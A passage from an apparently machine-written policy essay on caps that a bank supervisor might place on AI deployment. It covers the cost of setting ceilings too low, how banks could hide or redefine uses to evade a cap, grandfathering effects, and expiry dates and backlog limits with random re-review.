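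Setting the ceiling too low is also expensive. If the supervisor allowed 10 uses a month when the team could review 20, adoption would take 100 months instead of 50. The bank would lose another 25,000 use-months, worth $22.5 million after subtracting the $100 of expected harm that remains in each. The lower ceiling would not prevent any unreviewed uses, because the team could have reviewed all 20 each month.

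### How caps go wrong

A cap gives people a reason to hide what they use, which can make oversight worse. Suppose the bank wants to add 30 uses a month but the cap allows 20, so departments report 20 and start the other 10 without reporting them. Without the cap, all 30 would have joined the review queue, and the team would have cleared it by month 50, after about 8,300 unreviewed use-months. With the cap, the official figures show no backlog because the 333 hidden uses never join the queue, but those uses add up to about 11,100 unreviewed use-months by month 50 and another 333 every month after that.

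Inspectors could compare the bank's register with its software bills and network traffic. An amnesty for uses that a bank reports voluntarily would also help, because an employee who admits to using a forbidden tool may otherwise lose access to it.

Activity can also move to firms that the cap doesn't cover. If only banks have to slow down AI lending, a borrower can go to an online lender that runs the same model with fewer reviewers. A rule that applies to all loans in a country, whoever makes them, would prevent the simplest version of this, but it would need a regulator with authority over both kinds of lender.

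Who gains from a cap depends on how it treats existing uses. If the supervisor announces the limit a year in advance and exempts anything already running, banks will deploy as much as they can before the deadline. The rule will then cause the rush it was meant to prevent and protect the banks that took part in it. A national quota allocated in order of application would have a similar effect. The American vehicle quota avoids some of this by giving newcomers and established makers the same limit of 2,500 vehicles.

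Banks could also change what counts as one use. A bank could add 100 tasks a month under a cap of 20 uses by combining five tasks into each agent. If the supervisor counted tasks instead, the bank could define each task more broadly. Weighting each use by the money or the number of customers it affects would be harder to game, because a bank already has to record its loans and payments.

Some caps outlast the reason for them. The quota of 2,500 vehicles has survived repeated attempts to change it, and Wells Fargo spent seven years under a cap that its managers had expected to last about one. A regulator who lifts a cap is blamed if something then goes wrong, while keeping it harms customers who never learn what they missed. An expiry date would make the regulator justify keeping the cap. For example, a cap might lapse after two years unless the supervisor published evidence that reviewers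 were still behind.

After Waymo's cars returned to the freeways, they repeated the mistake that had stopped them in May, which shows the risk of relying on an end date alone. A limit on the backlog needs no end date, because it stops restricting deployment once the reviewers catch up. But a bank in a hurry can catch up by approving uses without properly examining them, so outside reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of the approved uses.
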